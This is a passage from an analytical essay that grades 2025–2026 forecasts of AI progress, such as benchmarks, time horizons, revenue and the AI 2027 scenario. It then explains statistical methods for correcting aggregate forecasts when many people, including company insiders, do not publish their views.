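Todd expected more from FrontierMath than most people did, yet the best score passed his figure for the end of 2026 a year early. Murphy and colleagues found that only 23% of LEAP's experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written for governments, repeated the panel's median forecasts of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, and AI passed both within seven months.

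The time-horizon forecasts became outdated even faster. When LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon METR had published was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted about six hours by December, which still looked reasonable in October.

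The largest miss was in mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, in November 2026. That was about 28 years before the median date in ESPAI. A researcher with that median who assumed the same chance of a solution each year until one was found would have put the chance of a solution so soon at only about 4%.

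LEAP's experts were closer. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, though a quarter of them gave it less than 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected the wave of results in mathematics. He predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

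Superforecasters had underestimated AI before. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI later achieved on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%. One of those results was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems earned in July 2025 and to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did and nine years earlier than the median member of the public.

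### Forecasts that held up

Most forecasters, including Todd, predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. People can therefore underestimate what AI can do without underestimating how soon the economy will change.

Some forecasts of AI ability were also accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts from 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research, too low on tests of computer use and cybersecurity, and too high on a test of ordinary programming.

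These enthusiasts did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

Individual forecasters' records can be just as mixed. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra revisits her January forecasts of whether AI would be able to do ten tasks by the end of the year. She had given five easier tasks an 80% chance each and five harder ones a 20% chance each, so she expected about five successes. By mid-August, AI had managed about four, counting a doubtful case in mathematics. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, although no AI system was close to organising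 a wedding for 100 guests.

### The pace measured against AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* was among the most aggressive detailed forecasts when it came out in April 2025. Its authors have since measured actual progress as a fraction of the pace they described. At 75% of that pace, a change predicted for one year after publication takes 16 months.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on a programming test by the middle of 2025, but AI had reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation also grew more slowly than that of the scenario's leading company, although its revenue was slightly ahead.

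*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. At 75%, AI would reach full coding automation in mid-2027. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning at a rate of about $65 billion. The scenario also included China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the authors think they would probably have heard if this had happened.

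The exact percentage depends on choices the authors had to make. In February, they got 65% by averaging across categories of prediction, but a simple average of the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median was 84%. For the August estimate, they dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They disclosed all this, and there are good reasons to prefer recent data, but the February and August figures don't measure quite the same thing.

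Even by the lowest figure, events stayed closer to *AI 2027* than to most experts' forecasts. Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. A reader who dismissed it in 2025 because its authors wanted attention would have ended up with a worse forecast.

### Each influence beside the record

Confidentiality, enthusiasm, hype and the other influences on public forecasts push in different directions, so one can ask which of them the record fits.

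| Influence | Expected effect | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders who expect early dates keep quiet | Public forecasts too late | Most were too late |
| Enthusiasts join the field and volunteer for surveys | Public forecasts too early | Enthusiasts were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue |
| Companies promote themselves | Leaders' forecasts too early | Leaders were slightly too early |
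| Journalists prefer dramatic predictions | The most famous forecasts too early | Several famous deadlines passed unmet |
| Forecasters stay near the consensus | Public forecasts change too slowly | Benchmarks overtook the medians repeatedly |

The record compares published forecasts with events, not with what people believe, so it can't show whether silent insiders made the public average too late, even though the first row seems to support that view. If a public average turns out to be three years too late, silent insiders might account for the whole error. But the record would look the same if everyone's beliefs had been five years too late and vocal enthusiasts had pulled the published average two years earlier.

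The effect of selecting for enthusiasm is the easiest to judge. If people who expect fast progress are more likely to publish, everyone else's beliefs must have been even further below the actual outcomes than the published forecasts were. LEAP's data fit this, since the public expected less progress than the experts on most questions and was further off. Selection in favour of enthusiasts therefore probably made published forecasts more accurate in this period.

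### Withheld knowledge or neglected evidence

There are two main explanations for why outsiders were too slow. They may have lacked facts that companies kept secret, or they may have had enough facts and given them too little weight. Todd's scorecard fits both, because under either one, forecasts would lag behind events and company leaders would do better than outsiders.

The withheld-knowledge explanation has at least one good example. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast of the next five years that proved very accurate. OpenAI hired him a year later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he had limited freedom to speculate in public while he worked there, and the sequel he had promised did not appear. It came out as *AI 2027* after he left. For about two years, the public heard much less from one of the best forecasters, who expected fast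 progress.

But Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 forecast before he joined OpenAI, so he didn't need the company's secrets to get it right. Likewise, few of the 421 people in Epoch AI's survey can have known what the companies would release, since most were juniors or had no experience in AI, yet they forecast the FrontierMath score to within a percentage point. They expected a higher score by the end of 2025 than Todd, writing months later, expected by the end of 2026.

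Todd's account of his own mistakes also concerns public evidence. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

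Inside information would have helped him, but perhaps not very much. An insider in August 2025 who could see results 2.5 months early might have known of scores approaching 40% on FrontierMath. Those scores would have shown that 32% was too low for the end of 2026, but an insider would still have had to trust the trend to expect 94%.

The revenue forecasts show roughly how much the missing facts mattered. Epoch AI's survey gave participants an outdated combined revenue figure of $4.7 billion, and many of them assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. If they had tripled the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, they would have forecast $19.2 billion instead of $16 billion. So the outdated figure accounts for at most $3.2 billion of a $14.4 billion shortfall. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8, and company staff might have anticipated that growth a few months before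 everyone else.

Simple rules that use no secret information have also done well. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended current trends, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. By the summer of 2026, start-ups were using AI forecasters to make large profits on prediction markets.

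Secrecy may matter more for sudden advances than for steady trends. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician's lecture on AI and discovery, partly credits an internal company model for September's result on a Millennium problem. Staff who worked with such models could have expected a breakthrough weeks or months before anyone else. Still, a contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) bet in May that AI mathematics was not about to plateau, after reading a public proof. Secrecy also can't explain ESPAI's median of 2054, because in December 2024 no company had a model that could solve a Millennium problem.

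LEAP's industry members gave much the same forecasts as its other experts. This is only weak evidence against insiders having a large forecasting advantage, since many people in the AI industry never see a frontier company's secrets.

Neglected evidence therefore seems to explain most of the benchmark misses better than withheld knowledge does, though withheld knowledge probably made them somewhat worse. A stronger test would compare forecasts that insiders and outsiders made on the same day about the same question. Hardly any such pairs are public, because insiders' forecasts tend to go unpublished.

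### How a scorecard chooses its forecasts

A scorecard is also a collection, and whoever compiles it decides which forecasts to grade. On 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger listed 11 prominent predictions, five of them settled. The one success was a prediction by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's claim in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them
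- Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

All four expected too much too soon. A list of famous predictions with deadlines in the recent past would tend to show this error, because only people who expected something early set such deadlines. The one success, Yudkowsky's prediction, was part of a bet with the researcher Paul Christiano, who thought gold less likely. If the list had included Christiano's side instead, it would have contained a forecast that was too slow.

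AI Forecast Ledger has so few entries that small editorial changes matter. Three weeks before 4 September, it listed 12 predictions and rated one of the unsettled ones as on track. By 4 September, it rated three as on track.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) goes further and includes only failures. It lists one missed prediction from each of 29 people. Schmidt's entry is his 2025 prediction that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, while his successful forecast about mathematics was ineligible. Only one of the 12 recent entries was too pessimistic.

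Scorecards of milestones have the opposite problem. A milestone that researchers expected in 2054 can enter a scorecard in 2026 only by arriving early. Suppose 100 milestones are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, and forecasters know this, so they correctly give each a median of ten years. After two years, about ten milestones will have arrived, on average nine years before the median. Someone who graded only those ten would conclude that the forecasts were far too late, even though the forecasters had expected about ten arrivals by then.

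Todd's scorecard has some of this bias. In October, he could already count his FrontierMath forecast for December 2026 as too low, but he could not yet count his revenue forecast of $225 billion as too high. Grading every question on a fixed date avoids this problem. Epoch AI's survey did this at the end of 2025, and its benchmark errors were smaller and went in both directions. Early grading therefore probably exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated progress, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because revenue was also far above the forecast when graded on a fixed date.

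The choice of questions also matters. Cotra notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. In mathematics, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems that its researchers selected in advance, with a budget of $300 per problem. The best system solved two. A count of every open problem that AI has solved gives a very different impression because it leaves out failed attempts.

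Todd also had a stake in the result. He had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and a finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress makes that argument look stronger. He did report his own worst misses, and other people can check most of his figures. A bigger weakness is that many of his questions are linked. The same new models raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened time horizons and brought in revenue, so several underestimates may reflect a single surprise.

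### Longer ranges and earlier decades

Forecasters have erred in both directions, so eighteen months of unusually fast AI progress can't show that they always underestimate it. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, although Keenable notes that Minsky later disputed the quotation. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in clean technology, including how cheap green hydrogen would become.

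Verdicts on the same period can also differ. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked ESPAI's 2016 forecasts after ChatGPT came out and judged them "just right" overall. An earlier post on Planned Obsolescence found that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. The 2016 survey covered 32 milestones, including folding laundry, which AI still couldn't do, so slow progress in some areas could offset fast progress in language.

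Most long-range forecasts can't yet be graded. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s in which groups of experts gave human-level AI a 10% chance by dates between 2020 and 2024, and a 50% chance by dates between 2040 and 2050. The early dates have passed, but this tells us little about the forecasts' accuracy because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen. Short-range results don't settle the matter either, since accuracy on resolved questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risks.

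In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast that will soon come due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why its author was sceptical. If Todd's rule for six-month forecasts scaled in proportion to a forecast's length, powerful AI could arrive on time or as late as 2030, so a leader whose six-month forecasts are only slightly too early could be years too early about AGI.

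## Correcting a public aggregate for missing forecasts

An analyst who wants to know what everyone believes about AI, including people who never publish, has to decide what to assume about the missing forecasts. Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for opinion polls. Some of their methods assume nothing about the people who stay silent and give a safe but very wide range. Others assume a complete model of why people stay silent and give a single number, which may be wrong.

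All of these methods assume that the published forecasts are honest. An analyst who suspects shading, such as the impatience that Hoga and Lehmann describe, has to correct the individual forecasts before using them.

### Bounds that assume nothing

Suppose a survey's organisers ask 1,000 researchers whether they expect AGI by 2035. Only 150 answer, and 90 of them (60%) say yes. If the other 850 would all have said no, the true share is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. If they would all have said yes, it is 94%. Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, the analyst can say only that the true share is between 9% and 94%.

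With a response rate r and a share p of respondents who say yes, the limits are rp and rp + (1 − r). The gap between them is 1 − r, the share of people who didn't answer. Inviting 100,000 researchers would not narrow the gap if 85% still didn't answer.

The economist Charles Manski worked out these bounds in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) recounts that three statisticians had suggested a similarly cautious approach in 1954, but that one of them later decided it gave values too large to be useful. Many pollsters would agree, since US election polls commonly have response rates below 2% (Dominitz and Manski 2025, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*), which would make their bounds at least 98 percentage points wide.

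Manski thinks researchers should publish the wide bounds anyway and then show what each extra assumption adds. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, a principle he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Worst-case bounds are even less helpful for dates. If more than half the people surveyed don't respond, the median for the whole group could be anywhere, because the nonrespondents might all expect AGI next year or never. This applies to ESPAI, which had a response rate of 15%. A mean date is even harder to bound, since one nonrespondent who expects AGI in the year 10,000 can move it a long way.

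The bounds become useful when nearly everyone answers. LEAP's organisers invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 took part. If all 60 answer a question, the median for the full 67 must lie between the 27th and 34th earliest of those 60 answers, whatever the other seven would have answered.

AI Impacts made a similar check on ESPAI's estimate of extinction risk. About 5% of the people who answered at least one question did not finish the survey. Even if these were the least worried 5%, the true median would be the answer now at the 47.5th percentile, which is still a 5% risk. This check does not account for the 85% who never started the survey.

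An analyst can sometimes narrow the bounds by comparing groups that hold the same beliefs but respond at different rates. ESPAI's organisers created two such groups in 2023 when they chose at random whom to offer $50. Suppose 20% of the paid group answered a yes-or-no question and 55% of those said yes, while 10% of the unpaid group answered and 70% of those said yes. The bounds on the true share of yes answers would be 11% to 91% from the paid group and 7% to 97% from the unpaid group. The true share has to lie inside both ranges, but the first range already lies within the second, so the comparison doesn't narrow it. The comparison helps much more when response rates are high.

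### Weighting by group

To get a single number, most analysts assume that the members of a group who don't publish forecasts think like those who do. They can then weight each published forecast by one divided by its publication probability.

In the example of 100 people with quiet insiders, 5% of the insiders and 30% of everyone else published. The published mean was 2038.4, while the true mean was 2036.8. Counting the one published insider as 20 people and each of the other 24 published forecasters as 3.3 people recovers the true mean. But an analyst would have to guess the insiders' 5% publication rate, and the corrected mean depends on that guess.

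| Assumed chance that an insider publishes | People the one insider stands for | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 40 | 2035.5 |
| 5% (correct) | 20 | 2036.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 2037.7 |
| 30% (same as everyone else) | 3.3 | 2038.4 |

A guess of 10% removes less than half of the bias, while a guess of 2.5% overcorrects and leaves the mean almost as far from the truth as before, in the opposite direction.

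Analysts can estimate the correction instead of guessing it if they know something about everyone they contacted. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the researchers knew the field, publication and citation rates, career length and previous AI use of every scientist, including those who didn't reply. For each field, they estimated how likely a person with those traits was to respond, and gave more weight to respondents whose traits made a reply less likely. They also capped the largest weights so that a few unusual respondents could not dominate the result.

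This requires a list of everyone who could have answered, which the organisers of ESPAI and LEAP have but Metaculus does not.

The correction can be unreliable for small groups even when the analyst has the right probabilities. In the example, one insider carries a fifth of the total weight. If that person expected 2040 instead of 2029, the corrected mean would be 2.2 years later. If the 20 insiders decide independently, there is also a 36% chance that none of them would publish, and weighting cannot correct for a group with no published forecasts.

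### When silence depends on the belief itself

Weighting fails when beliefs affect who publishes within a group. Suppose the one insider who publishes is a sceptic who expects the milestone in 2042, and the employer would object to the other insiders' forecasts but not to this one. The uncorrected mean is then 2038.9. Weighting the sceptic's forecast to stand for all 20 insiders gives the group its correct share of the mean, but because the sceptic's view is unrepresentative, the mean moves to 2039.4, further from the true 2036.8.

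Voter turnout shows how large this problem can be, because the true figure is known. After the 2020 US presidential election, researchers mailed a questionnaire to 8,000 addresses. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports that 86% of the respondents analysed said they had voted. Weighting the answers by traits such as age, race and education lowered the figure to 81%, still well above the official turnout of 66.4%.

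Weighting removed only about a quarter of the error because non-voters were less likely to reply than voters of the same age, race and education. Some respondents may also have falsely said they voted, which weighting would not have corrected either. In that case, nonresponse explains less of the error.

Statisticians disagree somewhat about how much weighting can achieve. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) concludes that weighting may remove some bias but that some kinds of selection need stronger assumptions. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) calls weighting useless if the analyst knows nothing about what non-respondents think. The first view seems right when a trait strongly predicts both what people forecast and whether they withhold it, as working for an AI company might.

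In ESPAI, however, most of the traits that Grace and colleagues compared had no clear link with when people expected human-level AI. Weighting on such traits could hardly change the average, even if it was badly biased. So when a survey's organisers report that weighting made little difference, readers learn that the measured traits don't matter much, but not that the people who didn't respond agree with those who did.

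### Selection models

A selection model describes people's beliefs and their willingness to publish together. In the version that the economist James Heckman made famous in the 1970s, each person has a forecast and a degree of willingness, and publishes if the willingness is high enough. Both follow bell curves, and ρ is the correlation between them. If σ is the standard deviation of people's forecasts, then:

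published mean = true mean + ρσλ

The number λ depends only on the share of people who publish. It is about 1.76 if 10% publish, 1.40 if 20% publish, and zero if everyone does. The analyst can observe the published mean and λ, but not ρσ or the true mean. The analyst can't solve for both unknowns with one equation, and so needs something that changes how many people publish without changing what they believe.

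Offering payment to a randomly chosen group makes it possible to estimate the selection effect. Suppose 10% of an unpaid group answer, with a mean forecast of 2036, and 20% of a paid group answer, with a mean of 2037. The payment brought in more reluctant people, who expect later dates. In a Heckman selection model, the mean among those who answer equals the true mean plus ρσλ. Here ρ is the correlation between willingness to answer and forecast date, σ is the standard deviation of the forecasts, and λ is the inverse Mills ratio, which is about 1.755 at a 10% response rate and 1.400 at 20%. Since λ differs by about 0.355 and the means differ by one year, ρσ must be −1/0.355, or about −2.8 years. The true mean is then 2036 + 2.8 × 1.755, or about 2041.

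The model turns a one-year difference between paid and unpaid respondents into a correction of four or five years. It assumes that the 80% who did not respond differ from the paid respondents in the same way that the paid respondents differ from the unpaid ones, but to a greater degree. It also magnifies chance differences between the two groups, since each extra year of difference would move the estimate by about five years.

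ESPAI's payment trial was too small to support this correction. Each test group had about 1,000 people. If 100 answered in one group and 200 in the other, and their forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 years, chance alone would typically make the two means differ by more than two years. The organisers also offered the money to the unpaid group a few days later, which ended the comparison.

Payment has another limit. Fifty dollars may persuade a busy academic, but it won't persuade an engineer who could lose millions of dollars of shares. For insiders, an analyst would need something that changes how free they are to speak. There are several candidates, none of them clean:

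- US limits on non-disparagement clauses don't protect supervisors, but being a supervisor affects what a person believes as well as whether they publish.
- OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, but their beliefs were probably changing anyway as new models came out.
- A quiet period ends on a date that depends on lawyers and regulators. But it mainly restricts executives, and there are too few of them to analyse.
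- An employee who reaches a vesting date has less to lose by speaking, and probably has the same timeline as the week before. This looks the most promising, but someone would need vesting dates and public statements for hundreds of people.

Survey organisers can also use what they already know about how much effort each answer took to get. In the turnout study, 87.9% of people who answered the first mailing had voted, compared with 81.9% of those who answered only after a later one. The researchers could calculate from the official result that about 42% of those who never answered had voted. An analyst who assumed that these people voted at the same rate as the late respondents would have overestimated their turnout by about 40 percentage points.

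Li and colleagues instead assumed that voting had the same effect on a person's willingness to reply at each of the first two attempts. In their model, a voter's odds of replying were about 4.7 times those of a similar non-voter. Applying this to the people who never replied gave an estimated turnout of 66.5%, almost exactly the official figure. But the margin of error ran from 55% to 78%, and another version of the method gave 61%, so the close match was partly luck.

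ESPAI's organisers could try the same method, since they sent reminders and know who answered when. The 2023 invitations and reminders went out over less than two weeks, so people's reasons for answering probably didn't change much during that time. But the organisers couldn't check the result against an official figure, as one can with turnout, because nobody can count how many researchers really expect AGI by 2035.

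The size of the correction also varies widely by question. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, used people's ratings of an interview to judge how reluctant they had been to take part. People who disliked the interview were much less satisfied with their lives. Correcting for this raised the estimated share of Americans not at all satisfied with life from 2% to 15%, but the same correction hardly changed the figures on the death penalty.

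An analyst can't reuse a correction from another subject, or even from another question in the same survey. A person's view of extinction risk might affect whether they answer an AI survey even if their view of when AI will fold laundry doesn't.

Lafférs and colleagues' model can work without anything like random payment, but it then relies on the assumption that beliefs and willingness to respond follow bell curves. They warn that this reliance is heavier when few people respond and selection is strong, which may well be the case for AI surveys, with their response rates of 15% or less.

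### How different the silent would have to be

An analyst can work out what the people whose forecasts are missing would have to believe for a conclusion to be wrong, without estimating what they actually believe. Readers can then judge whether those beliefs are plausible.

In the survey of 1,000 researchers, 60% of the 150 respondents expected AGI by 2035. If fewer than about 48% of the nonrespondents expected it, then most of the 1,000 did not. A gap of 12 percentage points between respondents and nonrespondents is plausible, so the survey gives only weak evidence of what the majority thinks.

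Anthropic's staff survey, in which 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, is much more robust to missing answers. Only about a quarter of employees answered, so the worst-case bounds on the share of all employees who expected this are still wide, at 23% to 98%. But most employees would doubt it only if no more than 36% of those who didn't answer expected it. That would make them about as sceptical as the general public, among whom 39% of those with an opinion expected it. It seems unlikely that the employees who didn't answer differ so much from those who did.

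An analyst can also set a limit in advance on how far nonrespondents differ from respondents, and report the resulting range. If the limit is 10 percentage points in either direction, the 60% becomes a range of 51.5% to 68.5%. Dominitz and Manski recommend assumptions of this kind because they are weaker than assuming no difference, but the limit is hard to justify.

A published median is easier to correct by considering who is more likely to publish. People are "early" if they expect the milestone before the published median and "late" if they expect it after. Half the published forecasts are early, so if early people are k times as likely to publish as late people, early people make up 1/(1 + k) of everyone. The true median is at a different point among the published forecasts, which the analyst can look up if the organisers release the full set of answers.

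| How often early people publish, compared with late people | Share of everyone who is early | Where the true median lies among published forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 67% | 37.5th percentile |
| Equally often | 50% | 50th percentile |
| 1.5 times as often | 40% | 58th percentile |
| Twice as often | 33% | 62.5th percentile |
| Three times as often | 25% | 67th percentile |

However large k is, the true median in this calculation is never later than the 75th percentile of the published forecasts. This limit assumes that the published late forecasts are typical of all late forecasts. If people who think AGI will never arrive are the least likely to publish, the true median could be later than the limit.

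There is a little direct evidence about how people who don't give forecasts differ from those who do. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from the early 2010s. The researchers worried that people who thought human-level AI unlikely were ignoring it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had refused to answer, calling the questionnaire "a waste of time". The researchers chose 28 non-respondents at random and sent them personal emails pressing them to reply.

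Only three of the 28 did. Two of them expected human-level AI earlier than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third expected it earlier than the mean but later than the median. This is the right kind of test, and it gives no sign that the people who hadn't responded were sceptics. But the other 25 still didn't respond, and someone as hostile as Dreyfus would surely have been among them.

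For ESPAI, Katja Grace of AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll in which something like 10% of non-respondents may have skipped the survey because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. In the example of 1,000 researchers, if 10% of non-respondents had skipped it for that reason and all of them would have said no, the share expecting AGI by 2035 would fall from 60% to about 55%, still a majority.

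### Silence as evidence

Sometimes an analyst wants to know what one person's or one company's silence means. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the answer:

new odds = old odds × (chance of silence if the hypothesis is true) / (chance of silence if it is false)

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has privately had a result that would bring AGI much closer. If it has, a given employee has a 95% chance of staying silent about timelines, because the company has told staff to be careful. If it hasn't, the chance of silence is still 80%, because most people never publish a forecast. When the employee says nothing, the outsider's odds rise from 1 to 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, so the probability rises from 50% to 54%.

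The outsider can infer very little from silence here because the employee would probably have been silent anyway. Silence is much stronger evidence when it breaks a habit. Suppose a forecaster who publishes an update every quarter would skip one 10% of the time for ordinary reasons, but 70% of the time after learning something confidential. If the outsider initially thought there was a 10% chance that the forecaster had learned something confidential, a missed update would raise it to 44%. Flyorov's inference about the American bomb worked because the silence he noticed broke a habit.

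The calculation also depends on whether silence is evidence for or against a breakthrough. If employees were more likely to hide disappointing results than alarming ones, silence would be evidence against one. An outsider who isn't sure which motive is stronger should hardly update.

An outsider can apply the formula to each silent employee separately only if the employees decide independently whether to speak. With 20 silent employees, doing this raises the probability of a secret breakthrough from 50% to 97%. But if one email from the company's lawyers silenced all 20, their combined silence may be little stronger evidence than one person's.

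### Forecasts that share a source

The same caution applies to people who publish. Twenty forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.9 independent forecasts under the formula given earlier.

That formula comes from the variance of an average. If each forecast has error variance v, the average of n independent forecasts has variance v/n. If each pair of errors has correlation c, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n, because errors that people share don't cancel out. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives a similar limit for experts' probabilities, where a large group with equal correlations is never worth more than 1/c independent experts.

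Correlated errors among forecasters should make an analyst less sure of their average. If each forecaster is typically wrong by ten years, the average of 20 independent forecasts would typically be wrong by about 2.2 years. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it would typically be wrong by about 7.2 years. An analyst who ignored the correlation would report a range about a third as wide as it should be.

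If only some forecasts share a source, the discount should also change the average. Suppose 15 people took the date 2030 from the same report, while five others each worked out 2040 for themselves. The simple mean is 2032.5. If the analyst counts the 15 as one forecast, the mean is 2038.3. That discounts the 15 too heavily if some of them checked the report carefully before they agreed with it, so the right average is probably between the two.

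Shared sources can be hard to spot. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) reviews research on networks where people exchange estimates, so a person's own information can return to them in someone else's estimate. For example, a forecaster who moves their prediction earlier because the Metaculus median did may be reacting partly to their own previous prediction.

If an average forecast matched past events, that is weaker evidence that the individual forecasts were independent than it seems. Manski points out that, under common measures of error, the error of an average forecast is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds even if every forecaster copied the same report.

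The discount doesn't correct for selection. If the same filter kept sceptics out of all 20 forecasts, the average would still be too early, and the discount would only make the analyst less confident in it.

### Whether adjustments can produce any answer

An analyst who wants an earlier or later date can get it from these methods by changing the assumed publication rates. The same 25 published forecasts have a mean of 2038.4. If the analyst assumes that insiders publish only 1% of the time, the mean becomes 2033.3. If the analyst keeps the correct 5% for insiders but assumes that sceptics also publish only 5% of the time, it becomes 2041.7. The analyst could justify either choice with a plausible story about motives.

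Manski calls this "conflating science and advocacy", meaning choosing assumptions "to generate a predetermined conclusion". He adds that the temptation is greater because both scientists and the public reward strong claims. A sceptic might conclude that analysts should not adjust the published number.

Treating a survey's published median as the view of the whole profession also assumes that the people who didn't answer think the same as those who did. Dominitz and Manski argue that researchers accept this assumption mostly out of convention, since it is only one of the possibilities that fit the data. Its main advantage is that nobody can tailor it to the result they want.

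An analyst can give an adjustment the same advantage by fixing it before seeing the forecasts. Grace and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan for the 2023 survey, and an analyst could preregister a set of publication probabilities. It would also help to report how much each added assumption narrows the range of possible answers, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) advises. Readers who reject an assumption can then use the range reported before it was added.

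An assumption about how often a group publishes is easy to check against the group's size. If insiders published only 1% of the time, the one published insider would represent 100 insiders, but the example has only 20. Anyone who knew roughly how many people work at AI companies could see the error. Assumptions about how beliefs affect who stays silent within a group are much harder to check this way.

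Analysts can also score their adjustments by applying a fixed rule to many short-range questions and checking whether the adjusted forecasts were more accurate than the raw ones. An analyst who kept choosing convenient adjustments would build up a poor record.

A good score wouldn't prove the analyst was right about selection, though. In 2025, raising every forecast of AI benchmark scores to account for insiders who stayed silent would have scored well even if their silence hadn't skewed the aggregate, because almost everyone expected too little progress. Testing a claim about people who didn't give forecasts requires finding out what they think, as the researchers who pursued those 28 non-respondents tried to do.

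On balance, the objection is a good reason to distrust an adjustment that an analyst makes after seeing the answer, but not to avoid adjusting altogether, especially when the analyst can report a range instead of a single corrected date.

### A procedure for one published median

Most readers can't see the individual answers and don't have time to fit a model, but they can still do a good deal with a single published figure. Suppose a newspaper reports that AI experts expect AGI in 2035, and according to the survey report, this is the median of 200 answers from 1,000 invitations.

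1. Find out what the figure measures. Check how the organisers defined AGI, and whether 2035 is the middle of people's individual dates. ESPAI's 2047 is instead the year in which the average of everyone's probability curves reaches 50%, so the percentile table does not apply to it directly.

2. Work out the response rate. Here it is 20%. Since more than half of the invited experts are silent, the survey alone puts no firm limit on the profession's median. If the organisers can't say how many people they invited, or if anyone could join, treat the figure as the view of the people who took part.

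3. Look for groups that are missing, such as company staff. If the organisers give results by group, give each group its proper share and see whether the date moves. If it doesn't move, don't conclude that the silent agree.

4. Choose a range for how much more or less often early people publish, and write it down before looking at what it implies. Without good evidence about who stayed silent, half as often to twice as often is a reasonable start. Then find the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the answers. If these are 2032 and 2040, read the headline as "probably between 2032 and 2040" for what the profession believes.

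5. Narrow that range only for evidence about this survey. It would help to know that people who answered after the last reminder gave later dates than those who answered at once, or that the organisers had pursued a random sample of non-respondents. A general story about hype or secrecy isn't enough.

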